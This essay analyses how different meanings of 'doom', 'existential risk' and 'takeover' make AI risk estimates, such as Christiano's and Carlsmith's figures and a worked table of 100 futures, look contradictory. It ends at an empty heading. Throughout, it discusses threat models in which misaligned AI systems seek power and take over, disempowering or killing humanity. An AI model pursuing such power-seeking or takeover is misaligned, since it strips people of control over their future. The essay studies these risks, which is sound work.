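# How differing definitions of doom make AI risk positions look contradictory

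## Why some positions on AI risk look contradictory

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence does very serious harm, up to human extinction. Researchers, company heads, politicians and journalists disagree about how large the risk is, and much of their argument relies on the terms "doom", "catastrophe", "existential risk" and "loss of control", none of which has one agreed meaning. A catastrophe may kill dozens of people or a tenth of humanity, depending on who is speaking. An existential risk may be a risk of extinction, or of a long and comfortable future that falls far short of what it could have been.

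A position on AI risk can look contradictory when the listener defines "doom" differently from the speaker. For example, "AI will probably take over, but doom is unlikely" sounds confused to someone who counts an AI takeover as doom, but it is consistent if the speaker uses "doom" to mean only that everyone dies.

### The term p(doom)

P(doom) is the probability a person gives that AI will lead to disaster, but people differ on which outcomes they count as disaster. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) means the probability of X. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler, who was not a pessimist or writing about AI in particular, wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently and suspected that some of them enjoyed the role of saving the world. AI researchers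 and LessWrong regulars adopted the term as shorthand. It became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work underlies modern AI, began to warn of the dangers.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists estimates from 0% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Part of that spread is disagreement about the world, but it is hard to say how much, because people who give a p(doom) are often answering different questions. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* explains the term as the strength of someone's belief that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, will "kill all humans" in the coming decades.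 *Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists several other readings. Some people mean that AI kills us within five to ten years, others within 80 to 200. Others mean that we die shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work), assuming that somebody does. Someone who thinks AGI is far off could honestly answer 1% if p(doom) means death within ten years and 50% if it means death soon after AGI.

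As early as 2010, the LessWrong post *Disambiguating Doom* separated five things "doom" might mean, including the death of billions, human extinction and the loss of much of the future's moral value. It also gave cases in which one of these happens without another.

### Two familiar sets of views

When a speaker doesn't say which outcome they mean, listeners tend to infer it from what they think the speaker believes, and most expect one of two sets of beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. But 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a statement that people in either cluster can accept because a risk can be catastrophic without involving takeover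 or extinction.

Leonard Dung sets out the pessimist's argument in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI*. Dung argues that the speed of recent progress suggests AI able to disempower humanity is practically possible by 2100. If it is possible, commercial and political incentives and failures of coordination mean that someone will build it. Aligning such an AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its designers intend, appears to be a hard technical problem. Dung concludes that the result is the "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction". The best-known version of the pessimist's argument is the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. So the pessimist most listeners have in mind expects powerful AI soon, hard alignment, a takeover by AI systems, and then everyone's death. Dung's conclusion is weaker, because it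 treats extinction as only one form that disempowerment could take. A reader can accept Dung's whole argument and still expect people to live.

The optimist denies most of the chain, believing that powerful AI is distant or will stay a tool that engineers correct as faults appear, and that an AI with no goal of taking over will not kill anyone to do so. Many people hold positions in between. Scott Aaronson, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is not nearly as confident of the doom scenario as Yudkowsky and Soares, partly because he does not know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a passage in which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, a self-described "rosy optimist", puts the chance of extinction at 2.6%. A few lines later, the passage gives rounded odds of one in fifty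 that AI will kill everyone "or leave the world no longer in humanity's hands", a broader outcome that should have a higher probability.

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's overall view. Cruxes about AI risk include how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether alignment is hard, whether a misaligned AI would take over, whether it would then kill people, and how bad the outcome would be if it let them live. These questions are logically separate, but people's answers tend to correlate, so a listener who hears "takeover is likely" expects the other pessimistic answers too, and is usually right. A mixed set of answers therefore surprises people even when the answers are consistent. Michael Nielsen holds one such set in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He notes that many people dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. Nielsen thinks this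 is a mistake, because the main danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to building dangerous technologies, and neither depends on an AI escaping anyone's control.

### Five odd combinations

Some positions sound stranger than Nielsen's but need only a definition to explain, while his takes a paragraph of argument. An odd combination is a pair of stated views that listeners expect not to go together, and five of them are common.

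- "Takeover is likely, but doom is unlikely." Doom here means mass death, and the speaker expects AI systems to end up in charge without needing to kill. Such people exist. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for the mildest scenario that respondents would still call doom, and about 80% of the 21 who answered did not count disempowerment. One participant gave 60% to disempowerment without mass loss of life, should AGI arrive, and a much lower figure to mass loss of life. That participant has a low p(doom) or a high one depending entirely on the definition.
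- "Doom is very likely, but most people will survive." This speaker is counting something other than deaths, usually humanity's hold on its own future. Among the poll's scenarios was one in which AGI takes control bloodlessly and gently prevents people from settling space while human welfare rises fast. One respondent classed even that as doom, because of what the long-term future would lose.
- "Extinction is unlikely, but an existential catastrophe is near certain." In its technical sense an existential catastrophe includes any permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. Nathan Barnard, in *Taboo P(doom)*, describes the extreme case. Everyone who is born lives a very good life, and humanity still fails to capture 99.99% of the future's value as a total utilitarian reckons it, that is, by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so that happy lives which never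 begin count as a loss.
- "An AI catastrophe is likely, but the chance of extinction is negligible." Arithmetic is enough here. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.
- "We have already lost control of AI, but the risk is low." The speaker may mean that nobody can now halt the development of AI, or only that ordinary people have no say in it. Neither kills anyone. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Levels of Doom*, remarks that many people already feel "both disempowered and OK".

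### Alice and Bob

Nesov, a regular writer on LessWrong, had earlier illustrated the problem in a comment under King's post, using a five-line dialogue with the speakers' private thoughts in brackets. His premises are that existential risk includes both extinction and disempowerment without extinction, and that people often use "doom" to mean existential risk.

Alice says her p(doom) is 90%. She uses "doom" to mean disempowerment, and she is not especially worried that AIs will kill everyone.

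Bob replies by asking why AIs would kill everyone. He understands "doom" as The Spectator does, so he is challenging a claim that Alice has not made. The misunderstanding also hides how much they agree. Like Alice, Bob thinks disempowerment is very likely and is not very worried about everyone dying.

Alice could put him right at this point. Instead she asks for his number, which is what people generally do.

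Bob puts the probability of doom at about 5% and thinks building AI is worth the risk. By doom, he means everyone dying. He thinks human disempowerment is 95% likely, but he accepts that as part of building AI.

Alice does not reply. She now believes that Bob gives disempowerment a 5% chance, when he actually gives it 95%. From the figures they have exchanged, an onlooker would call Alice the pessimist and Bob the optimist. But disempowerment is the one outcome they have both estimated, even if not aloud, and Bob thinks it is more likely than Alice does.

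### Chalmers's test

Philosophers have long discussed disputes like these. William James described people arguing over whether a man "goes round" a squirrel that keeps to the far side of a tree trunk as he circles it. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he never gets behind it. Everyone agrees about who moved where, so once they separate the two senses of "going round", they have nothing left to argue about. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what an expression means and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that, and partly verbal when it arises only partly from that. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another, so whether a dispute over "doom is likely" is verbal depends on who is arguing.

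In his test, which he calls the method of elimination, both parties restate their views without the disputed word. If they still disagree about a claim that was part of the original dispute, the dispute had substance; otherwise it was wholly verbal. Without the word "planet", it is hard to find anything left to argue over in a dispute about Pluto, but the parties in a criminal trial will still disagree about who held the knife even if nobody says "murderer".

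Chalmers adds a variant for arguments over what something really is, in which one replaces the disputed word with numbered terms and asks about each separately. For AI risk, doom₁ might be extinction and doom₂ permanent disempowerment. If a replacement is also ambiguous, one repeats the procedure. "Disempowerment" often requires this, since it covers both a surveillance state and the gentle supervision in the poll.

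The method fails when a language has no other words for the disagreement. If "good" were a language's only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and confined to the most basic concepts. "Doom" is not one of them, because people can say "everyone dies" instead. The difficulty could return if two people agree on every forecast but disagree about whether an outcome is bad, and have no other words to explain why.

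Without the word "doom", Alice and Bob make similar predictions. Alice gives a 90% chance that humanity will lose the power to decide its own future, and she doubts that AI will kill everyone. Bob puts the chances of these outcomes at 95% and 5%. But Bob also says that building AI is worth the risk, and that claim doesn't depend on the word "doom". He would accept humanity losing control over its future in exchange for AI. Alice apparently would not, since she calls that outcome doom. Nesov does not give her view on building AI or her exact probability of extinction, so the comparison is incomplete. On the information he does give, the dispute is partly verbal, with an underlying disagreement about values.

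The forum poll's median answers were 15% for mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without it, each from a dozen people or fewer. Two people who shared both estimates would report different p(doom)s, 15% and 30%, if only one of them counted disempowerment as doom. If they also felt the same about each outcome, their disagreement would be merely verbal and would disappear if they stopped using the word "doom".

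In the comments on the same poll, one reader and the poll's organizer disagreed about a matter of fact. The reader objected that the scenarios between extinction and a good future are unstable, because once people are powerless and in the way, "you just end up dead". The organizer answered that sparing humanity would require almost nothing of an AI, and that even a trace of kindness might be enough. Both understood what "takeover without extinction" means, but they disagreed about whether it would last, which no definition will settle.

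It matters whether a dispute is merely verbal because, as Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. Telling Alice and Bob that they were only using a word differently would end their discussion before they reached the question of whether to build the AI system.

Differing definitions of doom can also make people seem to agree when they don't. A commenter in the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* imagines two people at a party who tell each other only the average of a list of numbers. Both say seven and think they agree, although their lists might have no numbers in common. Similarly, two people with the same p(doom) can have different outcomes in mind. In Barnard's example, one means machines that strip human bodies for their atoms, and the other means a slow disempowerment in which nobody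 dies. Preventing one may take quite different measures from preventing the other.

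## The outcomes people call doom and how they overlap

Much of the academic vocabulary for these outcomes comes from a philosophical paper, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). It sorts risks by how many people they threaten, from one person to all of humankind, and by whether the victims could recover. A stolen car and a fatal crash are both personal losses, but people can recover only from the first. A recession in one country and a genocide differ in the same way on a larger scale. Existential risks threaten everybody and allow no recovery. In Bostrom's words, the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

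This standard is stricter than the everyday meaning of "catastrophe" because the damage has to be permanent. Bostrom classes a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise excludes new dark ages, "terrible though they would be". So a disaster that kills 10% of humanity, the usual threshold for a mass-death catastrophe, need not be existential, because the survivors might rebuild within a century. It would be existential if they went back to subsistence farming and advanced civilization never returned.

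Bostrom's definition is also much broader than "extinction" because of the clause about potential. He divides existential disasters into four kinds, and only the "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never reaches what he calls posthumanity, a stage at which people or their descendants have far greater abilities than people have now. In a "shriek", humanity reaches that stage but realizes only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value. A badly programmed superintelligence is on his list twice, as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and pursues its mistaken goals. A permanent world tyranny can also be a shriek.

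Some of the entries would surprise readers who take "existential" to refer to dying. In one of the crunches, the transition to posthumanity proves too technically difficult and never happens. Bostrom also asks whether a smooth transition eighty years from now might qualify, since almost everyone alive today would die before it came. He concludes that it would if one judges what is desirable with special reference to people now alive, but he does not settle whether one should.

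Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts such catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a dystopia with "civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

The word "risk" also causes some confusion, though less. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds at least four uses of it: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the harm. If a risk is already a probability, "the probability of existential risk" is the probability of a probability, so a percentage makes more sense when it refers to the outcome, existential catastrophe. Authors also narrow "existential risk" to suit their subject. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* gives Bostrom's broad definition,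 which includes collapse and dystopia, but then considers only scenarios that involve extinction and treats "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as interchangeable. That is reasonable in a review of extinction, but a figure for extinction alone isn't directly comparable with one that uses Ord's definition, which covers other outcomes as well.

### Extinction with successors

On most of these definitions, human extinction is not always an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe runs down, so extinction can be a catastrophe only if it comes too early. Greaves also argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is the wrong thing to worry about. People might evolve into something else, or an artificial intelligence might replace them, and from an impartial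 point of view neither need be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make humans special. Even an AI that felt nothing might be an acceptable successor if it created large numbers of other beings whose lives went well.

Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" can include such heirs. His 2013 version, which Kasirzadeh quotes, keeps the phrase, adds that the extinction must be "premature", and specifies that the potential is for "desirable future development". Ord writes "humanity" instead. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that the word should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

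The two wordings still differ in meaning in unusual cases. If humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, it would be Earth-originating, but humans would not have given rise to it. Bostrom has written that such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers the phrase humanity or its "descendants".

An AI that killed everyone fits Bostrom's wording awkwardly, because the AI is itself an Earth-originating intelligence and would survive. He lists the case among the extinctions anyway. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This is a catastrophe because the AI does nothing worthwhile with the future. Two people can therefore agree that AI will replace humanity but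 disagree about whether this would be an existential catastrophe, because they expect the AI to do different things with the future.

### Losing power without losing lives

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) separates the loss of power from the loss of value. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The fifth is that AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

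The disempowerment could come from one AI system or from many that compete with each other. Carlsmith compares humans in that position to chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it. Disempowerment doesn't require anyone to die, because although AI systems could gain power over people through mass destruction, Carlsmith notes that they could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want.

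Carlsmith's last premise is separate because a reasonable person might accept all the others and reject it. Someone might think that very intelligent minds tend to converge on good aims, or that the AI systems in charge would be happy or would care about human interests to some extent. Carlsmith doubts this and gives the premise 95%, conditional on the rest, though he admits he hasn't thought about it very much. His original estimates multiply out to about 5.4% for disempowerment by 2070 and 5.1% for existential catastrophe, so for him the two are almost the same event. A reader who accepted his first five figures but gave the last premise only 20% would agree with him about disempowerment and put existential catastrophe at about 1%.

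Carlsmith is concerned only with disempowerment that nobody chose. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right if people do it deliberately and understand what they are doing. A voluntary handover that left AI systems with effectively all power would therefore be a takeover in the broad sense, but not the outcome whose probability Carlsmith estimates.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers more outcomes than Carlsmith does. It describes four branches that AI-related harm might follow: a disruption or catastrophe from which people can recover, the irreversible collapse of civilization, humanity's permanent loss of influence over where civilization is going, and human extinction. The last three are existential endpoints, and an existential catastrophe happens if at least one of them does. Because these endpoints can overlap, adding their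 probabilities can overstate the probability of existential catastrophe.

Each endpoint concerns a different aspect of the future, so the death toll is a poor guide to whether an event is existential. A large and healthy population could remain powerless forever, while the survivors of an enormous disaster could still recover. People often delegate decisions to machines and can usually take them back, so Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential endpoint only when people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Showing that a loss is permanent requires a reason to think that recovery will stay out of reach, not just a failure to recover by a particular date.

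People also build assumptions about speed into "doom". Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Ord's account encourages this view because he treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption build up and interact, gradually weakening institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

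The two hypotheses describe different routes to disaster, and either can end in a permanent loss. Someone who says "I don't believe in AI doom" may be rejecting only the sudden version. A forecaster who counts only takeovers will leave out an accumulative collapse, which can happen without AI systems ever being in charge.

### One set of beliefs about 100 futures

A hypothetical example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose a forecaster considers 100 futures equally likely and sorts them by outcome. She assumes that more than a tenth of humanity dies only in the futures with extinction or war, so the other takeovers and the tyranny involve no mass death.

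| Futures | What happens | Extinction | Mass death | Existential catastrophe | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | AI takes over, everyone dies and little of value follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | AI takes over, people survive and the future loses most of its value | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | AI takes over, people survive and the future is good | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | An AI-aided war kills over 10% of humanity and the world recovers | No | Yes | No | No |
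| 5 | Humans keep control of AI but a permanent tyranny forms | No | No | Yes | No |
| 40 | None of these | No | No | No | No |
| 100 | Total | 10 | 15 | 40 | 50 |

Her p(doom) is 10% if doom means extinction, 15% if it means mass death, 40% if it means existential catastrophe, and 50% if it means AI takeover. If she counts every row except the last as doom, it is 60%. She can say that takeover is as likely as not and that doom is unlikely without contradicting herself.

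In the table, every future with extinction is also a "yes" in the other three columns, but this is partly because of the example chosen. An engineered virus could kill everyone with no AI in charge, which would be extinction without takeover. People could also die out over centuries by having too few children, without any event killing a tenth of them within five years. Extinction counts as existential here only because little of value follows it. But extinction does permanently disempower humanity by definition, because no people are left to make decisions.

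Takeover and existential catastrophe overlap in 35 futures, but neither contains the other. Another 15 takeovers turn out well, and 5 existential catastrophes happen under human rulers. The forecaster therefore gives a takeover a 70% chance of being an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gives 95%. Mass death and existential catastrophe overlap even less, in 10 futures. Someone who pictures existential catastrophe as a very large disaster that escalates would examine the 15 mass-death futures, find the 10 that end in extinction, and miss the other 30 existential catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against this kind of omission, saying that the total has to include existential outcomes that arise without a civilization-scale catastrophe unless one explicitly assumes that their probability is zero.

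The forecaster's figure for existential catastrophe is the least firm of the four, because it depends on how much value a future must lose to qualify. Greaves requires the loss of a "large fraction" and suggests that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold. Suppose that, of the 25 bad takeovers, 10 lose 60% of the future's value and 15 lose 95%, and that the extinctions and tyrannies lose nearly everything. The probability of existential catastrophe is then 40% with the 50% threshold and 30% with the 90% threshold, though the forecaster expects the same things to happen in both cases.

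It also matters how one measures potential. Ord deliberately leaves this open, but he mentions the simple method of looking at the best future still available. Carlsmith sees a problem with that method. A totalitarian regime or a ruling AI could choose an excellent future if it wanted to, in the sense that a person standing at a window could jump out. If that is enough to make the excellent future available, the tyrannies and the bad takeovers may not have destroyed humanity's potential, even if it is certain that their rulers will never choose better.

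Greaves suggests using expected value instead, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. In the example, suppose each of the 60 good futures (the good takeovers, the recoveries from war and the futures where none of the listed outcomes happens) has a value of one, and the rest have a value of zero. The average over all 100 futures is 0.6. Among the 50 takeovers it is 0.3, because 15 of them are good. A takeover therefore removes half the expected value of the future, which is exactly the 50% threshold and well below the 90% one. On this definition, the forecaster could deny that takeover as such is an existential catastrophe, even though she thinks most takeovers would lead to the loss of nearly everything.

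That calculation assumes that a takeover causes the drop in value and is not just a sign of it. Greaves illustrates the difference with a permanent dictatorship whose subjects still hope to overthrow it. Their expectations collapse when they learn that it is permanent, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictatorship took power.

The three-endpoint definition gives a higher total. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that people could permanently lose their influence and still be prosperous, so their formal definition includes the 15 good takeovers if those are permanent, which brings the total to 50 existential catastrophes. The tyrannies would raise it to 55 if rule by a few humans counts as humanity losing its influence, but Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence has to be spread among people. They also say that classing disempowerment as existential involves a judgment about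 which kinds of influence matter. A forecaster who thinks the good takeovers preserve what matters could therefore reject the higher total.

### What an extinction figure leaves open

A listener often hears only one number. Suppose it is the speaker's probability of extinction, p, and that the speaker counts every extinction as an existential catastrophe. Then the probability of existential catastrophe can't be lower than p, because it includes all the extinction futures. It can be anything from p up to 100%, depending on what the speaker expects if people survive:

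P(existential catastrophe) = p + (1 − p) × q

Here q is the probability of an existential catastrophe given that humanity does not go extinct. In the example, p is 10%. Of the 90 futures without extinction, 30 are existential catastrophes, so q is one third, and the formula gives 10% + 90% × 1/3 = 40%. Knowing the probability of extinction is not enough to work out q.

Nesov, who wrote the dialogue between Alice and Bob, has used this gap to argue that a low p(doom) may be much less reassuring than it sounds. He observes that people who discuss p(doom) often have only the most extreme outcomes in mind, so a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90 to 98% chance of existential catastrophe. If doom means extinction, the formula gives a q of 87.5% for the 90% figure and 97.5% for the 98% figure. Someone with these estimates would think that people will probably survive, but almost always with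 a drastically reduced future.

Nesov gives an example of a reduced future that many people would not call doom. In it, humanity keeps the solar system, and AI systems take nearly everything else in the roughly four billion galaxies reachable from Earth. Nesov counts this as an existential catastrophe even if people live very well, as they do in Barnard's extreme case.

The bound also works in the other direction. If someone gives a probability for existential catastrophe, the probability of extinction can be anything from zero up to that figure. Some numbers therefore tell a listener far more than others:

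- Extinction at 95% puts existential catastrophe between 95% and 100%.
- Extinction at 2% allows existential catastrophe to be anywhere from 2% to 100%.
- Existential catastrophe at 2% puts extinction between 0% and 2%.
- Existential catastrophe at 95% allows extinction to be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

A single estimate settles the probability of both extinction and existential catastrophe only if it puts extinction very high or existential catastrophe very low. As Nesov points out, such estimates leave little room for permanent disempowerment. A very low estimate for extinction, or a very high one for existential catastrophe, leaves the other probability most uncertain.

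Nesov suspects that people sometimes benefit from the ambiguity. He borrows the idea of a motte and bailey, in which a speaker defends an easy claim (the motte) but would like the audience to accept a bolder one (the bailey). "Everyone probably won't die" can serve as the motte for "humanity will probably keep its future". Pessimists can do something similar. A speaker may defend a very high p(doom) by including moderate disempowerment in it, while the audience thinks of extinction, to which the speaker gives only about 50%. Both moves are arithmetically possible, but how often anyone makes them depends on what individual speakers expect to happen to the survivors.

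Nesov proposes that people state their probability of permanent disempowerment as well as of extinction. This helps, but only partly. The forecaster in the example would report 10% for extinction and 40% for survival under AI rule. A listener would then know that she sees a 50% chance of AI takeover, but would still have to ask how much of the 40% consists of good futures. She would answer 15 percentage points.

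Some readers objected to Nesov's use of "existential". One argued that in ordinary English, a war is existential for a country if it might destroy the country, and nobody uses the word for a war that merely limits the country's future growth. The same reader thought an AI was very unlikely to take most of the universe and still leave people alone, so such cases hardly mattered in practice. Nesov replied that a word's meaning shouldn't depend on the speaker's forecast. Someone who thinks survival under AI rule is very unlikely can treat extinction and existential catastrophe as nearly the same, but will misunderstand anyone who thinks survival is likely.

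Another reader objected that Bostrom's definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include AI systems that people built. If those systems did something worthwhile with the galaxies, the future might not be an existential catastrophe, even with humans confined to one solar system. The reader added that an AI willing to leave people the solar system would probably not have wholly alien values. Nesov's 90 to 98% therefore depends both on how little the AI systems would leave for people and on an assumption about what they would do with the rest.

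The possibility of worthy successors also weakens the bound, which holds only if every extinction is an existential catastrophe. Without that condition, one multiplies p by r, the probability that extinction would be an existential catastrophe if it happened:

P(existential catastrophe) = p × r + (1 − p) × q

When r is 100%, this is the same as the earlier formula. When r is lower, even a very high extinction figure becomes ambiguous. Someone who is 95% sure that AI will replace humanity, and certain that the replacement would be worthy, would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5% or less.

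## Forecasters whose numbers depend on the outcome asked about

Some forecasters already give separate figures for separate outcomes, as Nesov proposes. When the same person gives each figure, any gap between them comes from the questions, not from a difference of opinion.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote out his answers to several versions of the question "what's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?" He had seen people misinterpret a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast.

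He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share human values or care a lot about helping humans. The figure is the sum of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build.

He put the probability of most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labor obsolete, at 20%. AI takeover accounts for 11 of those percentage points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, account for 9.

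His highest figure, 46%, was for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. He got it by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. The 11% for deaths in a takeover doesn't appear in the sum because the 22% already includes it. Sorting the numbers by takeover and by deaths gives this table:

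| | AI takeover | No AI takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people die within ten years | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Most people survive the ten years, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Total | 22% | 24% | 46% |

Christiano's p(doom) was 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question. The largest figure is more than double the smallest because it includes a 26% chance of futures in which most people are still alive after ten years.

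Christiano had once put the risk of losing control of the universe to AI at about 20%. A tweet later gave his p(doom) as 50%, and a reader asked whether he had seen new evidence. He replied that he was still guessing 10 to 20% for humans irreversibly losing control of AI systems. He thought the 50% was his estimate for an irreversibly messed-up future, which the tweet had presented as the probability of AI killing everyone. He added that he generally doesn't know what people mean by p(doom).

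Another reader gave 80 to 90% to an irreversibly damaged future and had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. After seeing the 46%, the reader said they were closer than they had seemed. By Chalmers's test their disagreement was partly verbal, because some of the gap disappeared once both were talking about the same outcome. Roughly 35 to 45 percentage points remained.

Two people can also give probabilities for the same outcome under different conditions. A third reader gave at least 95% to disaster if efforts to govern AI fail. Christiano answered that he would give takeover about 50% if nobody made any policy effort to avoid it, and he thought the difference reflected a real disagreement. The reader then explained that the 95% assumed people do make an effort and it proves insufficient. The two numbers were not directly comparable, but Christiano was right that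 he and the reader disagreed. The reader was confident that aligning a superintelligence is much harder than building one, and Christiano had little sympathy for confidence either way.

### What the 2023 figures leave out

Christiano asked people to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He also used some labels loosely. When a reader asked whether "dying" meant literally everyone, he replied that by "most" humans he meant more than half. But in the sum for the 46%, he had labelled the 9% for mass death without takeover as "additional extinction probability". He conceded that this was imprecise and that he had assumed mass death and extinction were about equally likely. The survivors of a war that killed 60% of humanity might recover, and if such survivors always did, the 46% would fall to 37%.

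Dividing 11 by 22 shows that Christiano gave at least a 50% chance that a takeover would eventually kill most people. A reader who had charted the figures noticed that his estimate could be higher, because the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, and a takeover could happen in that period but kill most people later. If Christiano gave such delayed deaths 3%, the chance would be 14 divided by 22, or 64%. We can infer little about extinction from these figures, since some people might survive even if most were killed.

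It is safer to divide the 20% chance that most people die by the 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future, because both figures use the same ten-year window. This gives a 43% chance that most people die if humanity messes up its future. One commenter guessed that everyone dies in fewer than 70% of the cases where most people die, which would mean extinction in under 30% of the futures humanity messes up.

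Another commenter built a similar set of estimates from scratch. They set aside 33% for outcomes that fit no category, then gave a tenth of the remainder to disastrous misuse of AI. They split the rest 60 to 40 between people solving alignment first and AI taking over first. That comes to 24% for takeover and 31% for doom, including misuse. But the commenter expected many humans to live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, so they put the chance of everyone dying at 15 to 20%.

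### Christiano's figures in 2026

Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has become much more worried about the next few years. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Irreversible loss of control presumably means that humanity could never again direct AI. The headline is about extinction, which Christiano has always treated as a separate question.

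Christiano kept takeover and deaths separate when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today, and even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition or shortly afterwards.

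Reports from the same month give several figures:

- Christiano puts an AI takeover within the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- He puts a takeover within three years at nearly 50% if AI labs fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).
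- He gives "maybe 20 percent" to AI misalignment ending a person's normal life within a year, because they are dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. Wilkins (2026) quotes this in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*.
- He sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This comes from an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*.

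Three of Christiano's figures concern a single year, but they don't contradict each other because they are for different outcomes. The one in three is the probability that an AI exists that could overthrow a government, whether or not it tries. The 20% is for disruption, including to people who suffer collateral damage, and the 10% is for a takeover. If the 20% and the 10% assume the same conditions, at least half of the disruption he expects would happen without a takeover that year.

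His estimates of 22% in 2023 and nearly 50% in 2026 rest on different conditions, so they don't show that his estimate has more than doubled. The 22% allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, while the newer figure assumes that the labs do too little. The closest match from 2023 is the 50% he gave for a takeover with no policy effort, although the two conditions are not identical. On that comparison the probability has hardly moved, but he now expects a takeover within three years, whereas before he gave no date. A list of his p(doom) figures would misrepresent this large change in his view.

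Wilkins also quotes Christiano telling the audience that, for most of them, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. The claim ranks causes of death, so it could be true even if AI killed well under half of the people in the room, as long as no other single cause killed more.

### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths in a takeover

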